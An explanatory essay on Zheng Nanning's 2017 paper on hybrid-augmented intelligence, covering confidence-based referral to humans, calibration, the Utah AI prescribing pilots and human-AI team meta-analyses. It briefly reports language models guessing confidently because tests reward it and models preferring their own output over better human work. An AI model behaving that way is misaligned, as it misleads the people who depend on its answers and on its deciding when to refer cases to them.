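# Zheng Nanning's 2017 paper "Hybrid-augmented intelligence: collaboration and cognition"

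## What the paper is and how it defines hybrid-augmented intelligence

Hybrid-augmented intelligence is artificial intelligence (AI) that either includes a person in the system or has a built-in model of human thinking. Translators also render the Chinese term, 混合增强智能, as "hybrid enhanced intelligence". Zheng, Liu, Ren and colleagues set out the idea in *Hybrid-augmented intelligence*, a 27-page survey in the February 2017 issue of *Frontiers of Information Technology & Electronic Engineering*. They hold that machines cannot completely replace people, however intelligent they become, and that AI should therefore incorporate people or a model of human thinking.

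Zheng Nanning, the first author, works on computer vision and pattern recognition at the Institute of Artificial Intelligence and Robotics of Xi'an Jiaotong University. He was the university's president from 2003 to 2014. He belongs to the Chinese Academy of Engineering, a national body of senior engineers that advises the government and funded part of the work. Most of his eight coauthors came from the same university.

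The journal received the manuscript on 16 January 2017 and accepted it on 22 January. Xi'an Jiaotong University lists *Hybrid-augmented intelligence* as a peer-reviewed review article, but six days is little time for referees to test such a long argument. The authors report no new experiment, so the referees had no data to check, and the paper depends on its concepts and reasoning.

### AI 2.0 and the origin of the term

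Pan Yunhe, a computer scientist and former president of Zhejiang University, had used the term "hybrid-augmented intelligence" the year before Zheng and his coauthors did. In *Heading toward Artificial Intelligence 2.0*, Pan (2016) argued that AI was entering a new stage, which he named AI 2.0. He reviewed three failures: the disappointments behind James Lighthill's critical British report of 1973, Japan's fifth-generation computer project, and Cyc, an American attempt, begun in 1984, to write down all of common sense by hand. In each case, he thought, research no longer suited the information available to it. By 2016 the internet, phones, sensors and very large datasets had changed that information, and Pan loosely defined AI 2.0 as AI that suits this new environment and society's new demands.

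Pan expected progress in five technologies. Big-data-based intelligence turns large amounts of data into usable knowledge. Internet crowd intelligence organises many people online to solve a problem together, and cross-media intelligence combines text, images, sound and video. Autonomous-intelligent systems are machines such as driverless vehicles, which Pan considered more promising than robots built to resemble animals. The fifth is "human-machine hybrid-augmented intelligence", which is also one of his article's six keywords. Zheng and colleagues cite the article, and their survey is best read as a long elaboration of that fifth technology.

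The paper also belongs to a series. Pan was editor-in-chief of Frontiers of Information Technology & Electronic Engineering, which devoted its January 2017 issue to his theme. *Special issue on artificial intelligence 2.0* (Pan, 2017) introduced eleven papers in that issue, six of them reviews. The reviews covered big data, crowds, cross-media analysis, machine perception, unmanned systems and manufacturing, so hybrid-augmented intelligence was the only one of the five technologies without a survey. Zheng's paper appeared one issue later as the only article under the heading "Special Feature on Artificial Intelligence 2.0". The timing suggests that it was commissioned for the January issue and missed it, which would also help explain the quick acceptance.

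### Two definitions under one name

In their abstract, Zheng and colleagues propose to "introduce human cognitive capabilities or human-like cognitive models into AI systems". This covers both systems that draw on people's own cognition and systems that only model it.

The human-in-the-loop form, "human-in-the-loop augmented intelligence with human-computer collaboration", requires human interaction. A person is always part of the system and affects the outcome by giving a further judgment when the computer returns a result with low confidence. The cognitive-computing form is one "in which a cognitive model is embedded in the machine learning system". Its software or hardware imitates functions of the human brain to improve the computer's perception, reasoning and decisions. Its main components are intuitive reasoning, causal models and memory, and it can run without a person present.

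"Hybrid" therefore covers both a system that includes a person and a machine modelled on people. These are arguably one concept, since both draw on human cognition to make up for weaknesses in machine learning, and a designer who finds a person too slow or too expensive at some step might replace them with a model. On this reading, the two forms differ only in how the human contribution gets into the machine.

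Pan's article makes that reading hard to sustain. Pan granted that computer simulation of human intelligence is important, but he introduced hybrid systems "in contrast to such simulation". He described them as cooperation between computers and people that should produce more than the sum of its parts, which he wrote as "1 + 1 > 2". His examples were wearable devices, intelligent-driving vehicles, exoskeletons and surgery that surgeons and machines perform together, all of which involve a human body. The cognitive-computing form looks very much like the simulation he contrasted with hybrid systems. It is also close to the oldest ambition in the field, since Pan traced the simulation of human intelligence to the Dartmouth meeting of 1956, where AI got its name.

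A definition from outside China is stricter still. *A Research Agenda for Hybrid Intelligence* (Akata, Balliet and colleagues, 2020), by a group based mainly at Dutch universities, defines hybrid intelligence as "the combination of human and machine intelligence", which augments human abilities "instead of replacing them" and reaches goals that neither could reach alone. Akata and colleagues add that it requires interaction between people and artificial agents. A brain-like chip that works unattended does not meet this definition. The human-in-the-loop form does, though perhaps only just, because a person who only answers the computer's hard questions has a limited part in the partnership. Akata and colleagues want to go beyond established human-in-the-loop machine learning to reciprocity, in which the machine explains its reasons, adapts to its partner and keeps track of what the partner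 believes and intends.

Later Chinese writing did not settle the matter. Pan (2018), in *2018 special issue on artificial intelligence 2.0*, sorted that year's papers by subject and listed human-in-the-loop learning separately from brain-like learning. Under brain-like learning, he listed a paper by Zheng's coauthors Ma Yongqiang and Yu Siyu and others on spiking neural networks, which imitate the pulses of nerve cells. A later book chapter from Xi'an Jiaotong and Zhejiang universities, *Human–Machine Hybrid Augmented Intelligence*, defines its subject in terms of a "human–machine collaborative system" stronger than either party alone. The chapter then divides the subject into human-in-the-loop and "brain-inspired" categories, but the definition does not explain how a brain-inspired machine with no human partner would qualify.

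A cognitive model of the human collaborator could connect the two forms. A machine needs some model of the person it works with to collaborate well, and Akata and colleagues list such a model (psychologists call it a theory of mind) among their research questions. A cognitive model built for that purpose would directly serve the human-in-the-loop form. But Zheng and colleagues define the cognitive-computing form by its likeness to the brain and don't require it to support collaboration, so the two forms seem more like separate research programmes with a shared motive. Evidence for one is therefore not necessarily evidence for the other. A trial in which doctors and a program together outperform either alone supports the human-in-the-loop form, but has no bearing on whether engineers should copy the brain.

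### How the human-in-the-loop form works

Zheng and colleagues set out a procedure for the human-in-the-loop form. Suppose a hospital uses it to sort scans into normal and suspect. Engineers first train a model on scans that people have already labelled. The model then predicts a label for each new scan and attaches a confidence score, its estimate of how likely the label is to be right. If the score is high enough, the label stands; otherwise, the system refers the scan to a person, whose label replaces the model's. The person's label is also added to the training data for the next version of the model, and the system updates its knowledge base, the store of facts and rules it uses.

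The authors want the computer to do most of the work and human participation to be as small as possible. This seems a little odd given their definition, in which a person is always part of the system. The two are compatible if the person's share shrinks but never reaches zero, which is presumably what they intend.

An invented example shows how the procedure can help. Of 1,000 scans, the machine has high confidence on 800 and gets 98% of those right. It has low confidence on the other 200 and gets 60% of those right. A doctor gets 90% right, whether the scans are easy or hard.

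| Arrangement | Errors on the 800 | Errors on the 200 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine alone | 16 | 80 | 96 |
| Doctor alone | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Machine, with the 200 referred to the doctor | 16 | 20 | 36 |
| The same, if confidence is unrelated to correctness | 76.8 | 20 | 96.8 |

The machine and the doctor are almost equally accurate on their own, but together they make little more than a third as many errors as either makes alone. The improvement comes entirely from choosing which scans to refer to the doctor. In general, the number of errors avoided is the number of referred cases multiplied by the difference between the machine's error rate and the person's error rate on those cases. Here, referral avoids 200 × (0.40 − 0.10) = 60 errors. In the last row, the referred scans are a random sample, on which the machine errs 9.6% of the time, so the result is 200 × (0.096 − 0.10) = −0.8.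 The total is then about 97 errors, slightly more than the machine makes alone, even though the doctor has read 200 scans.

The same reasoning determines the cut-off. If the doctor's time costs nothing, the system should refer a case whenever the machine's chance of being right is below the doctor's 90%. This idea is much older than the paper. The engineer C. K. Chow worked out the best trade-off between errors and rejected cases for pattern recognition in 1970. Zheng and colleagues extend the rejection rule by adding the human's label to the training data.

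In the example, the doctor is just as accurate on the referred scans as on the rest. This assumption favors the arrangement, because scans that are hard for the machine may well be hard for people too. If the doctor gets only 75% of the referred scans right, the pair makes 66 errors, and at 60% the gain disappears.

Adding the doctor's labels to the training data also has weaknesses. If the doctor is right nine times in ten, 20 of the 200 added labels are wrong. The loop also cannot correct the machine's 16 confident mistakes, because those scans never reach the doctor.

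Another aim is to reduce human participation. A hospital can do this by improving the model, as the authors hope, or by lowering the cut-off. Suppose it lowers the cut-off so that the machine keeps 150 of the 200 doubtful scans. The doctor's workload falls by three quarters, but total errors rise from 36 to 81. Someone who looked only at the workload could not tell whether the model had improved.

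### How far confidence scores deserve trust

The procedure depends on how a model's confidence relates to its correctness, which researchers test in two ways. A model is well *calibrated* if, for example, about 80% of the answers it scores at 80% confidence are right. It *discriminates* well if its right answers tend to get higher scores than its wrong ones. Discrimination matters most for referral, because no cut-off can separate right answers from wrong ones if the scores are unrelated to correctness. A model that is right on 90% of the answers it scores at 99%, and on 50% of those it scores at 90%, is badly calibrated, but engineers can check it against known cases and move the cut-off.

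The evidence is mixed for the language models behind current chatbots. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) cite an earlier OpenAI result on GPT-4. After the initial training on text, the probabilities that the model gave to its answers on multiple-choice questions differed from its actual accuracy by 0.7 percentage points on average. The further training that turned the model into an assistant increased the difference to 7.4 points.

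Kalai and colleagues attribute confident errors largely to the way developers grade models. Most tests give a point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so always guessing earns the best score. OpenAI illustrated this with two of its own models on a set of short factual questions. The older o4-mini declined to answer 1% of them, got 24% right and 75% wrong. A small version of GPT-5 declined 52%, got 22% right and 26% wrong. The older model is slightly better by the usual score, but it would be far worse in a system like the one Zheng and colleagues describe, because it would get three quarters of the questions wrong without referring them to a person. The figures are dated, since newer models have replaced both, but they show that models with similar knowledge can differ greatly in how readily they refer questions to a person.

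They propose announcing a confidence target and penalising errors to match. With a target *t*, a right answer earns one point, "I don't know" earns zero and a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points. At *t* = 0.9 a wrong answer loses nine points, so answering raises a model's expected score only if it is right more than nine times in ten. The machine in the scan example should hand over to the doctor at the same cut-off.

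The person who receives a referral also needs good information. In *What large language models know and what people think they know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2025) asked people to read a model's explanations and judge how likely its answers were to be right. The readers overestimated the model's accuracy, and longer explanations made them more confident even though the answers were no better. The model's internal probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones better than the readers did. This is encouraging for automatic referral, but a doctor who sees the machine's proposed label and a fluent justification may no longer make an independent judgment that is right 90% of the time. A hospital that wants an independent judgment has some reason to hide the machine's answer until the doctor has given one.

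### Where the authors would apply it

Zheng and colleagues name seven fields of application: managing industrial complexity and risk, joint decision-making in companies, online learning, medicine and health care, public security, driving shared between a person and a machine, and cloud robotics, in which robots draw knowledge and computing power from remote servers. Most of these fit the referral procedure fairly easily, because a teacher or a company's managers can take up the doubtful cases when they have time.

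Shared driving fits it badly, because a doubtful case on the road cannot wait in a queue. At 100 kilometres an hour a car covers about 28 metres every second, and a driver who has been looking elsewhere must first work out what is happening. A low confidence score is useful here only if it comes early enough for the driver to act on it. The errors that matter most are those the machine makes with high confidence, because it then gives no warning. The scan example's constant 90% accuracy for the person would also be a poor assumption in a car, because as the machine drives better, the driver has to attend less often and is likely to be less prepared when the request comes.

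Driving also shows the two meanings of "hybrid". The paper's Chinese abstract mentions a competitive, adversarial method of cognitive learning and its use in autonomous driving, which belongs to the cognitive-computing form and points towards a car that needs no driver. Coauthor Xue Jianru had published work of that kind in the January special issue, describing a system that combines cameras, laser sensors and map data so that a robotic car can locate itself and detect obstacles. In the paper's list of applications, by contrast, a human drives at least part of the time. An engineer could pursue both, but they require different cars, and a successful driverless car would remove the reason for building the other kind.

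For public security, the paper has experts review results of "significant impact" whatever the confidence score, as well as doubtful results. This improves on its usual procedure, which refers only doubtful results to a person, because experts would also review some confident mistakes, such as one about a suspected attack.

However, experts who are less accurate than the machine can be useful for checking its answers, but would do harm if their answers replaced the machine's. Continuing with the invented figures, suppose that 50 of the 800 high-confidence cases have serious consequences. The machine gets about one of them wrong. If an expert who is right 90% of the time decides all 50 instead, the expected number of errors rises to five. Now suppose that the expert only checks the machine's answers, and that every disagreement leads to further investigation. If each case needs a yes or a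 no, and expert and machine err independently, they will disagree on about six of the 50 cases and both be wrong on roughly one case in 500.

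## Why the authors hold that machines cannot replace people

Referring doubtful cases to a person makes sense only while the person adds something. Zheng and colleagues think people always will: however intelligent machines become, they argue, machines cannot completely replace humans. The argument is scattered through the paper's introduction, its account of human-computer collaboration and its pages on medicine. It has four premises:

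1. The problems people face are open-ended, and nobody can model them completely.
2. Machine learning needs structured input and many samples, and it lacks common sense.
3. Machines serve people, and people are the final judges of what has value.
4. In some fields, such as medicine, a wrong decision is intolerable.

The words "however intelligent" extend the conclusion to every machine that anyone will ever build, so a weakness that engineers might fix cannot support it. The word "completely" weakens the conclusion, which would be true if a single human role survived. A reader could accept it and still see no reason for a doctor to look at any particular scan. To justify the human-in-the-loop form, the authors need to show that a person improves the result in the tasks they have in mind, or must take part for some other reason.

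### Open-ended problems

The premise about open-ended problems rests on two old difficulties in logic-based AI. The qualification problem is that nobody can list all the conditions an action needs to succeed, and the ramification problem is that nobody can list all its effects. For a kettle to boil, for example, it must contain water and be plugged in, the power must be on, and the fuse and heating element must be intact, and there are always more conditions to add. Boiling the kettle heats the water, but the steam may also set off a smoke alarm and wake a baby, or the extra current may trip a circuit that also supplies the freezer. Even thirty yes-or-no conditions give 2<sup>30</sup> combinations, which is more than a billion.

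Both difficulties face anyone who tries to write out a complete model, but a person can make tea without one. People assume that things are normal and investigate if the kettle stays cold. In 1980 John McCarthy, the computer scientist who named the qualification problem, proposed a logic that would let a program do much the same, by assuming that things are normal unless there is evidence otherwise. The premise therefore limits people as well as machines, so it does not by itself favour people.

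The authors could answer that people cope better with surprises. That was clearly true in 2017, but machines may catch up. A better answer is that people and machines probably overlook different things, so together they would miss less than either alone. This could justify keeping people involved even after machines became better overall.

### What machines can do now

The premise about data and common sense fairly described the systems of 2017. An image classifier then typically learned one task from thousands of labelled pictures. Developers still train today's general models on enormous amounts of data, but users can give them a new task in a sentence of ordinary language, often without any examples.

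Mathematics is the clearest counterexample, since nobody can supply labelled samples of a proof that nobody has found. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that the company's newest model solved two open problems in the physics of black holes. The model also put the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into a computer-checkable form in 30 hours.

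Results on ordinary paid work are more mixed. The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a human professional. Anthropic reports 41.3% for the newest model, Claude Fable 5.2, which means it still falls short on most projects. The best agent managed 2.5% a year earlier, when researchers introduced the index in October 2025.

The research group Epoch AI tests models on tasks from its own work, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and grades them by the standard it expects of employees. When Epoch researcher Anson Ho first tried to automate his own job, AI failed every task. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported that by October 2026 the two leading models averaged 65%. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) then reported tests of six models in November.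 Fable 5.2 averaged 82%, but none of the six met the employee standard on any task. In research tasks, they reused existing ideas, relied on first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings.

Hong also found that models preferred their own output to better human work. In the referral procedure, a model that overrates its own work will keep cases it should hand over.

The remaining weaknesses may not be a lack of common sense. The business professor Ethan Mollick defines artificial general intelligence as AI as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks that can be done on a computer. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) judged that Fable 5.2 "almost" qualifies. He still found areas where it falls well behind people, but wrote that simple errors no longer explain the gaps. These gaps are a good reason to keep people in many kinds of work today, but that reason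 has weakened quickly, and the authors need one that holds for machines of any ability.

### Who decides what has value

The premise about value does hold for machines of any ability. Even if a machine read every scan perfectly, the patient would still have to decide whether two more months of life are worth a painful treatment. A program might predict the patient's choice better than the family could, but a correct prediction would not give the program the right to choose. "Cannot replace" here means something close to "has no right to replace". No technical limit would stop people from handing this authority to machines, by law or by habit.

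People can also have authority over a task without taking part in it. They can set a machine's goals, inspect its results and withdraw it from use, just as someone who commissions a house can decide what it is for and reject the result without laying a brick.

John Whyte, chief executive of the American Medical Association, told Fortune (2026) that medicine is "about judgment, context, and accountability", and that clinical decisions without appropriate physician oversight put patients at risk. Better machines might supply the judgment and much of the context. Accountability is different, because a patient who is harmed needs a person or company to answer for it. That need not be a doctor who approved the decision, since the law can place liability on the company that runs the machine.

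A better argument for participation is that doctors who never read scans will eventually be unable to tell whether the machine reads them well, and will then have only formal authority over it. This is a good reason for people to keep doing some of the work, perhaps a regular sample, but it doesn't require a person in every system.

### When a mistake is intolerable

Suppose a wrong medical decision does harm *C*, and that a doctor errs with probability *h* and a machine with probability *m*. The expected harm is *hC* with the doctor and *mC* with the machine, so however large *C* is, expected harm is lower with whichever errs less often. The seriousness of medical mistakes therefore supports using human doctors only if they make fewer mistakes than machines.

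This calculation treats a doctor's mistakes and a machine's as equally harmful, which may be wrong. A program may make bizarre mistakes that no doctor would. One fault in a widely used program can also harm thousands of patients before anyone notices, whereas doctors tend to make different mistakes from one another. Both possibilities justify human checks, especially when a system is new.

The paper's example of success in medicine was IBM's Watson, a question-answering system that beat two champions of the television quiz *Jeopardy!* in 2011. IBM later sold a version to hospitals as an adviser on cancer treatment. Watson proposed treatments and a doctor decided, which kept a person in charge, as the authors recommend.

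IBM's Watson did not succeed in medicine. In February 2017, the month the paper appeared, the press reported that the MD Anderson Cancer Center in Houston had shelved its own Watson project. University of Texas auditors had found that the project cost about $62 million and that doctors had never used it to treat patients. In 2018 Casey Ross and Ike Swetlitz of the health news site STAT described internal IBM documents that recorded "unsafe and incorrect" recommendations from the commercial version, which had been trained largely on a small number of invented cases. In 2022 IBM agreed to sell much of its Watson health business. Doctors had the final say and could reject bad advice, but the advice was still not worth buying. The failure is weak evidence about how medicine would work without doctors, since hospitals did not use Watson that way.

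### The Utah acne pilot

A pilot that began in Utah on 5 October 2026 is a more direct test because it removes the doctor's approval in stages. The company Nolla Health lets an AI issue first prescriptions for acne. Patients answer questions and photograph their faces, and the app calculates a severity score (Sunil, 2026, *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor*). Only mild and moderate cases qualify, and severe or complex ones go to a doctor. Nolla's chief medical adviser, Zaid Fadul, told KSL that clinicians also handle any drug not applied to the skin (*Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*). The pilot therefore refers cases to clinicians based on risk, whereas Zheng and colleagues would refer them based mainly on the machine's confidence.

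*Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) notes three stages of physician review, and ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026) gives the details. For the first 100 patients, two physicians independently approve each prescription before the patient receives it. For up to 500 more, the AI prescribes directly and a physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly. After that, a physician reviews a 10% sample each month, plus every case that involves a side effect or an escalation. Moving to the next stage requires 95% agreement with physicians, no serious adverse events and the state's written approval. The first two stages last at least four and eight weeks respectively, so sampled review cannot begin before 28 December 2026.

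These conditions are less demanding than they may sound. If a proportion *p* of patients have serious events, the chance of seeing none among *n* patients is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*. Seeing no serious events in 100 patients is therefore compatible with a true rate of about 3%, and seeing none in 500 patients with about 0.6%. Acne creams rarely do serious harm, so the real rate is probably far lower, but the trial is too small to establish that. The agreement target also does not show whether the AI or the physician was right when they disagree.

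Sampling will catch common faults more reliably than rare ones. If a fault affects 20 patients in a month, a 10% sample has about an 88% chance of including at least one of them. If it affects five, the chance is 41%. Reviewing every side effect should help catch faults that cause visible harm, but not faults that only make a treatment ineffective.

*Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), signed by the Utah office and Nolla, keeps accountability separate from a doctor's participation. It forbids Nolla to disclaim liability for physical, medical or legal harm from the AI's outputs. It also states that the 12-month arrangement is not an endorsement by the state.

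Utah accepts some risk of error partly because the alternative may be no treatment. Zach Boyd, who directs the office, told KSL about a shortage of health workers, long waits and high prices. If a patient would otherwise wait months for a dermatologist, comparing the AI with a doctor leaves out the harm of waiting. Calling every wrong decision intolerable also ignores the harm of not acting.

In an earlier Utah pilot, the company Doctronic uses AI to renew existing prescriptions. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, the system's decisions in the first five months generally agreed with those of physicians, but the sample was small and Doctronic's own physicians did the reviewing. Eric Bressman, a physician at the University of Pennsylvania whom Sunil quotes, compares such programs to giving a medical licence to something that isn't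 human. He does not necessarily oppose AI prescribing, but wants it to meet standards as rigorous as those for doctors, which a sufficiently good machine could meet.

### Whether a team does better than either member

A person might improve a machine's results even if the machine makes mistakes less often than a doctor. Pan promises this with "1 + 1 > 2", and Zheng and colleagues also expect people and machines together to do better than either alone. To test this, researchers must measure the person alone, the machine alone and the two together. If the team outperforms the person but not the machine, working together has helped the person, but anyone who wants the best result should use the machine alone. The later chapter *Human–Machine Hybrid Augmented Intelligence* excludes teams that do worse from its definition, so its claim cannot fail this test.

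Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 370 results from 106 experiments that made all three measurements. They registered their plan in advance and searched three databases for studies published between January 2020 and June 2023. In *AutoAnalysis* (2026), they repeated the analysis for generative AI, the kind that produces text and images. AI agents searched for the studies, read them and extracted the data. Almost none of these studies had been in the 2024 analysis.

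Both analyses use Hedges' *g*, the difference between two average scores divided by the typical spread of scores, with a correction for small samples. A positive value means the team did better.

| | 2024 analysis | 2026 analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Type of AI | Mostly not generative | Generative |
| Results pooled | 370 | 1,955, of which 171 also measured AI alone |
| Team compared with humans alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
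| Team compared with the better of human and AI | −0.23 | −0.35 |

If scores follow a bell curve, a *g* of 0.53 means the average team did better than about 70% of people working alone. A *g* of −0.35 means it did better than only about 36% of the results of whichever party did better alone. The 95% confidence interval for the −0.35 runs from −0.52 to −0.18. This range includes the 2024 estimate, so there is no clear sign that teams have become worse. The whole range is below zero, and "1 + 1 > 2" was false on average in both sets of experiments.

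A simple model produces the same pattern. Suppose a machine is right 90% of the time and a person 80%. The person accepts the machine's answer in 70% of cases and otherwise uses their own, without knowing which is right. The team is then right 0.7 × 90% + 0.3 × 80% = 87% of the time, which is better than the person but worse than the machine. If their errors are independent, both are wrong in only 2% of cases, so the team could reach 98% if the person always chose the correct answer when either had it.

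The comparison is slightly unfair to teams, because picking the better of two measured scores tends to pick the one that had good luck. If person and machine are equal, and each average comes from 50 independent scores, this lowers the team's relative score by about 0.08, which is too little to explain −0.35. A more serious limitation is that the results vary enormously between experiments, and the estimate for generative AI depends on the few that tested the AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues also checked only 30 papers by hand at each step of their automated process.

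Because of this variation, the authors can reply that an average over many kinds of teamwork is weak evidence about a well-designed team. According to MIT Sloan, the business school where the analysts worked, the tasks that favoured teams in 2024 were those on which people outperform AI and those that involve creating content. In the 2026 data, teams did better relative to their stronger member when person and machine handled different parts of the work. This supports the authors, whose referral procedure also divides the work, although Vaccaro and colleagues warn that such comparisons are exploratory and do not establish a cause.

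People may also learn whom to believe. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) reanalyzes the 2024 data, adding information on whether participants found out how their decisions had turned out. It suggests that such feedback, together with explanations from the AI, can improve a team's results. People have little chance to improve in an experiment where they never discover their mistakes, but a hospital could tell its doctors what later tests showed.

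The best evidence for the authors' view comes from medical diagnosis. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses of over 2,100 written cases. Groups that combined people and AI models were more accurate than medical professionals or AI systems alone, because people and AI made different kinds of errors, which partly cancelled out. One would expect this advantage from the premise about open-ended problems, though written cases leave out much of what a doctor meets in a clinic.

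How long such an advantage lasts depends on the difference in skill between the people and the machine. Suppose two doctors and a machine vote on a yes-or-no diagnosis, each doctor is right 80% of the time, and all three err independently. If the machine is also right 80% of the time, the majority is right 89.6% of the time. The majority is more accurate than the machine alone until the machine's accuracy reaches about 94%. If the machine is right 97% of the time, adding the doctors lowers accuracy to 95%. Giving more weight to more accurate voters would avoid this loss, but at 97% the machine's vote would outweigh both doctors' votes combined, so the doctors would never change a diagnosis.

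## The research agenda: intuition, causal models and memory

The paper contains four research questions for each form of hybrid-augmented intelligence. For the human-in-the-loop form, the authors ask how to:

1. let people train machines through natural interaction;
2. combine human judgment and experience with the machine's strengths in logic and search;
3. connect what a system learns across different tasks and fields;
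4. build learning methods that draw on human knowledge as well as on large numbers of samples.

For the cognitive-computing form, they ask how to:

1. give machines a brain-like capacity for intuitive reasoning;
2. build causal models with which a machine can explain and understand the world;
3. use those models to support and extend what the machine learns by intuition;
4. make knowledge evolve, so that a machine learns how to learn and quickly applies what it knows to new situations.

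These are directions for research, and it would be hard to say when any of them was complete. Other researchers soon made progress on training by natural interaction. In June 2017 Paul Christiano and colleagues showed people pairs of short clips of a simulated robot and asked which was better. After about 900 choices, the robot had learned to do a backflip, a movement that would be hard to specify in code. Developers later used the same method to turn language models into assistants.

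The list for the cognitive-computing form draws heavily on *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People*, a 2016 article by Brenden Lake and colleagues, which Zheng and colleagues cite. Lake's group had already called for causal models that support explanation, intuitive theories that support learning, and learning to learn. Zheng and colleagues' main addition is the idea that intuition guides a search.

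### Intuition as a place to begin

"Hybrid-augmented intelligence: collaboration and cognition" treats solving a problem as a search through possible solutions. Intuitive reasoning is a fast judgment, based on experience, about where to begin the search and what to ignore.

A small example, not from the paper, shows why the starting point matters. Suppose a program uses gradient descent, repeatedly moving a little way downhill, to find the lowest value of f(x) = (x² − 1)² + 0.3x. The slope at x is 4x³ − 4x + 0.3, and at each step the program subtracts 0.05 times the slope from x.

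| Start | Slope there | After one step | Where descent stops | f at that point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x = 1.5 | 7.8 | 1.11 | about 0.96 | about 0.29 |
| x = −1.5 | −7.2 | −1.14 | about −1.04 | about −0.31 |

The program that starts at 1.5 stops at the poorer minimum. A hill with its top near x = 0.08 separates the two valleys, and a program that only moves downhill never crosses it.

The program doesn't need intuition here, because it could try several random starts. A start chosen at random between −2 and 2 lands in the better valley 52% of the time, and five starts include at least one good one about 97% of the time. But good starting points become more valuable as problems grow. If the program has to minimise the sum of ten such functions, each with its own variable, and doesn't know that it could treat them separately, only about one random start in 700 lands in the better valley for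 all ten.

This account explains what intuition would contribute but not how a machine would acquire it. Anyone who knows to start at −1.5 already knows roughly where the answer is. It would be more useful to explain how a program could learn this from experience, as the program in the paper's best example had done.

### AlphaGo with and without human games

DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in March 2016. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) describes its two kinds of neural network. A policy network suggests promising moves, and a value network estimates who is likely to win from a given position. A tree search then tries sequences of moves, spending most of its time on those the networks rate highly.

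A typical Go position offers about 250 legal moves, so looking four moves ahead means examining nearly four billion (250⁴) sequences. If AlphaGo's policy network narrows each choice to five moves, 625 sequences remain. The network learned from about 30 million positions in human games, and "Hybrid-augmented intelligence" describes it as having something like an expert's feel for the board. This is a fair reading, since the network guides where the search begins and which moves it ignores.

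Eight months after the paper appeared, Silver and Hassabis (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero*, described a DeepMind program that learned without human games. It began with random play and learned only by playing against itself, using one network in place of the earlier two. In each position the network proposed moves and the search improved on them. Training then adjusted the network to predict the search's choices and the game's winner, which made the next search better. After three days the program won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated Lee.

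In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues also trained a similar network on human games to see what those games had contributed. It predicted professional players' moves better than the self-taught network did, but it played worse.

AlphaGo Zero therefore supports the idea that a fast learned judgment should guide a slower search, but not the idea that the judgment should come from people or resemble theirs. Go suits this method unusually well because its rules are complete and every game has a clear result, so a program can generate as much experience as it needs. A hospital cannot find out how real patients would respond by simulating millions of treatments. Mathematics is more like Go because a computer can check a formal proof, and DeepMind later used a similar method to train AlphaProof, a program that proves theorems.

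### Whether intuition is more accurate

*Hybrid-augmented intelligence* also claims that people's intuitive judgments are more accurate than their analytic ones. It cites *Insight solutions are correct more often than analytic solutions*, a 2016 article by Salvi, Bricolo and colleagues on a narrower subject. In that research, people solved short puzzles, such as finding a word that forms a compound with each of "crab", "pine" and "sauce" (the answer is "apple"). After each answer, they reported whether it had come to them suddenly or through deliberate steps.

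Otto reports in *Trust Your Aha! Moments, Experiments Show They’re Probably Right*, a Drexel University news article, that 94% of sudden answers to word puzzles were right, compared with 78% of analytic ones. On puzzles with scrambled pictures, the figures were 78% and 42%. *The Cognitive Underpinnings of Multiply-Constrained Problem Solving* contains a similar result for three kinds of word puzzle, with 63% compared with 38% on one of them.

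However, these percentages leave out the puzzles that people did not answer. Suppose two people each solve 60 of 100 puzzles. The first leaves the remaining 40 blank, while the second guesses and gets four of them right. The first person's answers are all correct and only 64% of the second person's are, although the second has solved more puzzles. Something like this happened in the experiments, where people had 15 or 16 seconds per puzzle. Those who relied on insight tended to run out of time, while those who relied on analysis tended to guess at the last second. Salvi and colleagues' explanation is that an insight arrives only when the unconscious work is complete, whereas people can stop an analysis early and guess.

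An insight is thus rather like a high confidence score, because it indicates that an answer is probably right. It comes at the end of a search, whereas intuition as the paper describes it comes at the beginning, so even a large advantage for insight would be weak evidence about the paper's proposal.

Experience can also start people in the wrong place, like the descent that starts at 1.5. Grimmer, Laukkonen and colleagues (2022), in *Eliciting false insights with semantic priming*, had 150 students study lists of related words, such as "flowerpot", "shovel" and "seedling", and then solve anagrams. Some anagrams were traps, such as the letters of "endanger" arranged to look like "gardener". The students had a sudden but wrong insight on 37% of the traps, compared with 7% to 9% of the other anagrams. False insights felt nearly as strong as true ones, at 5.8 against 6.1 on a ten-point scale.

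The paper's reference list includes a study of such errors, Tversky and Kahneman's *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983). They asked people how many seven-letter words ending in "ing" they would expect in four pages of a novel, and the median estimate was 13.4. Other people estimated the number of seven-letter words with "n" in sixth place, and their median was 4.7. The second estimate should have been at least as large as the first, because every seven-letter word ending in "ing" has "n" in sixth place, but words ending in "ing" come to mind more easily. Tversky and Kahneman found the same kind of error in medical prognosis, and among experts as well as lay people.

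In 2009, Kahneman and the psychologist Gary Klein, who had long disagreed about experts, agreed that intuition should be trusted only when the environment is regular enough to predict and the person has had long practice with good feedback. Go meets both conditions, but many of the paper's proposed applications, such as managing industrial risk, meet them less well because serious accidents are too rare to give people much practice.

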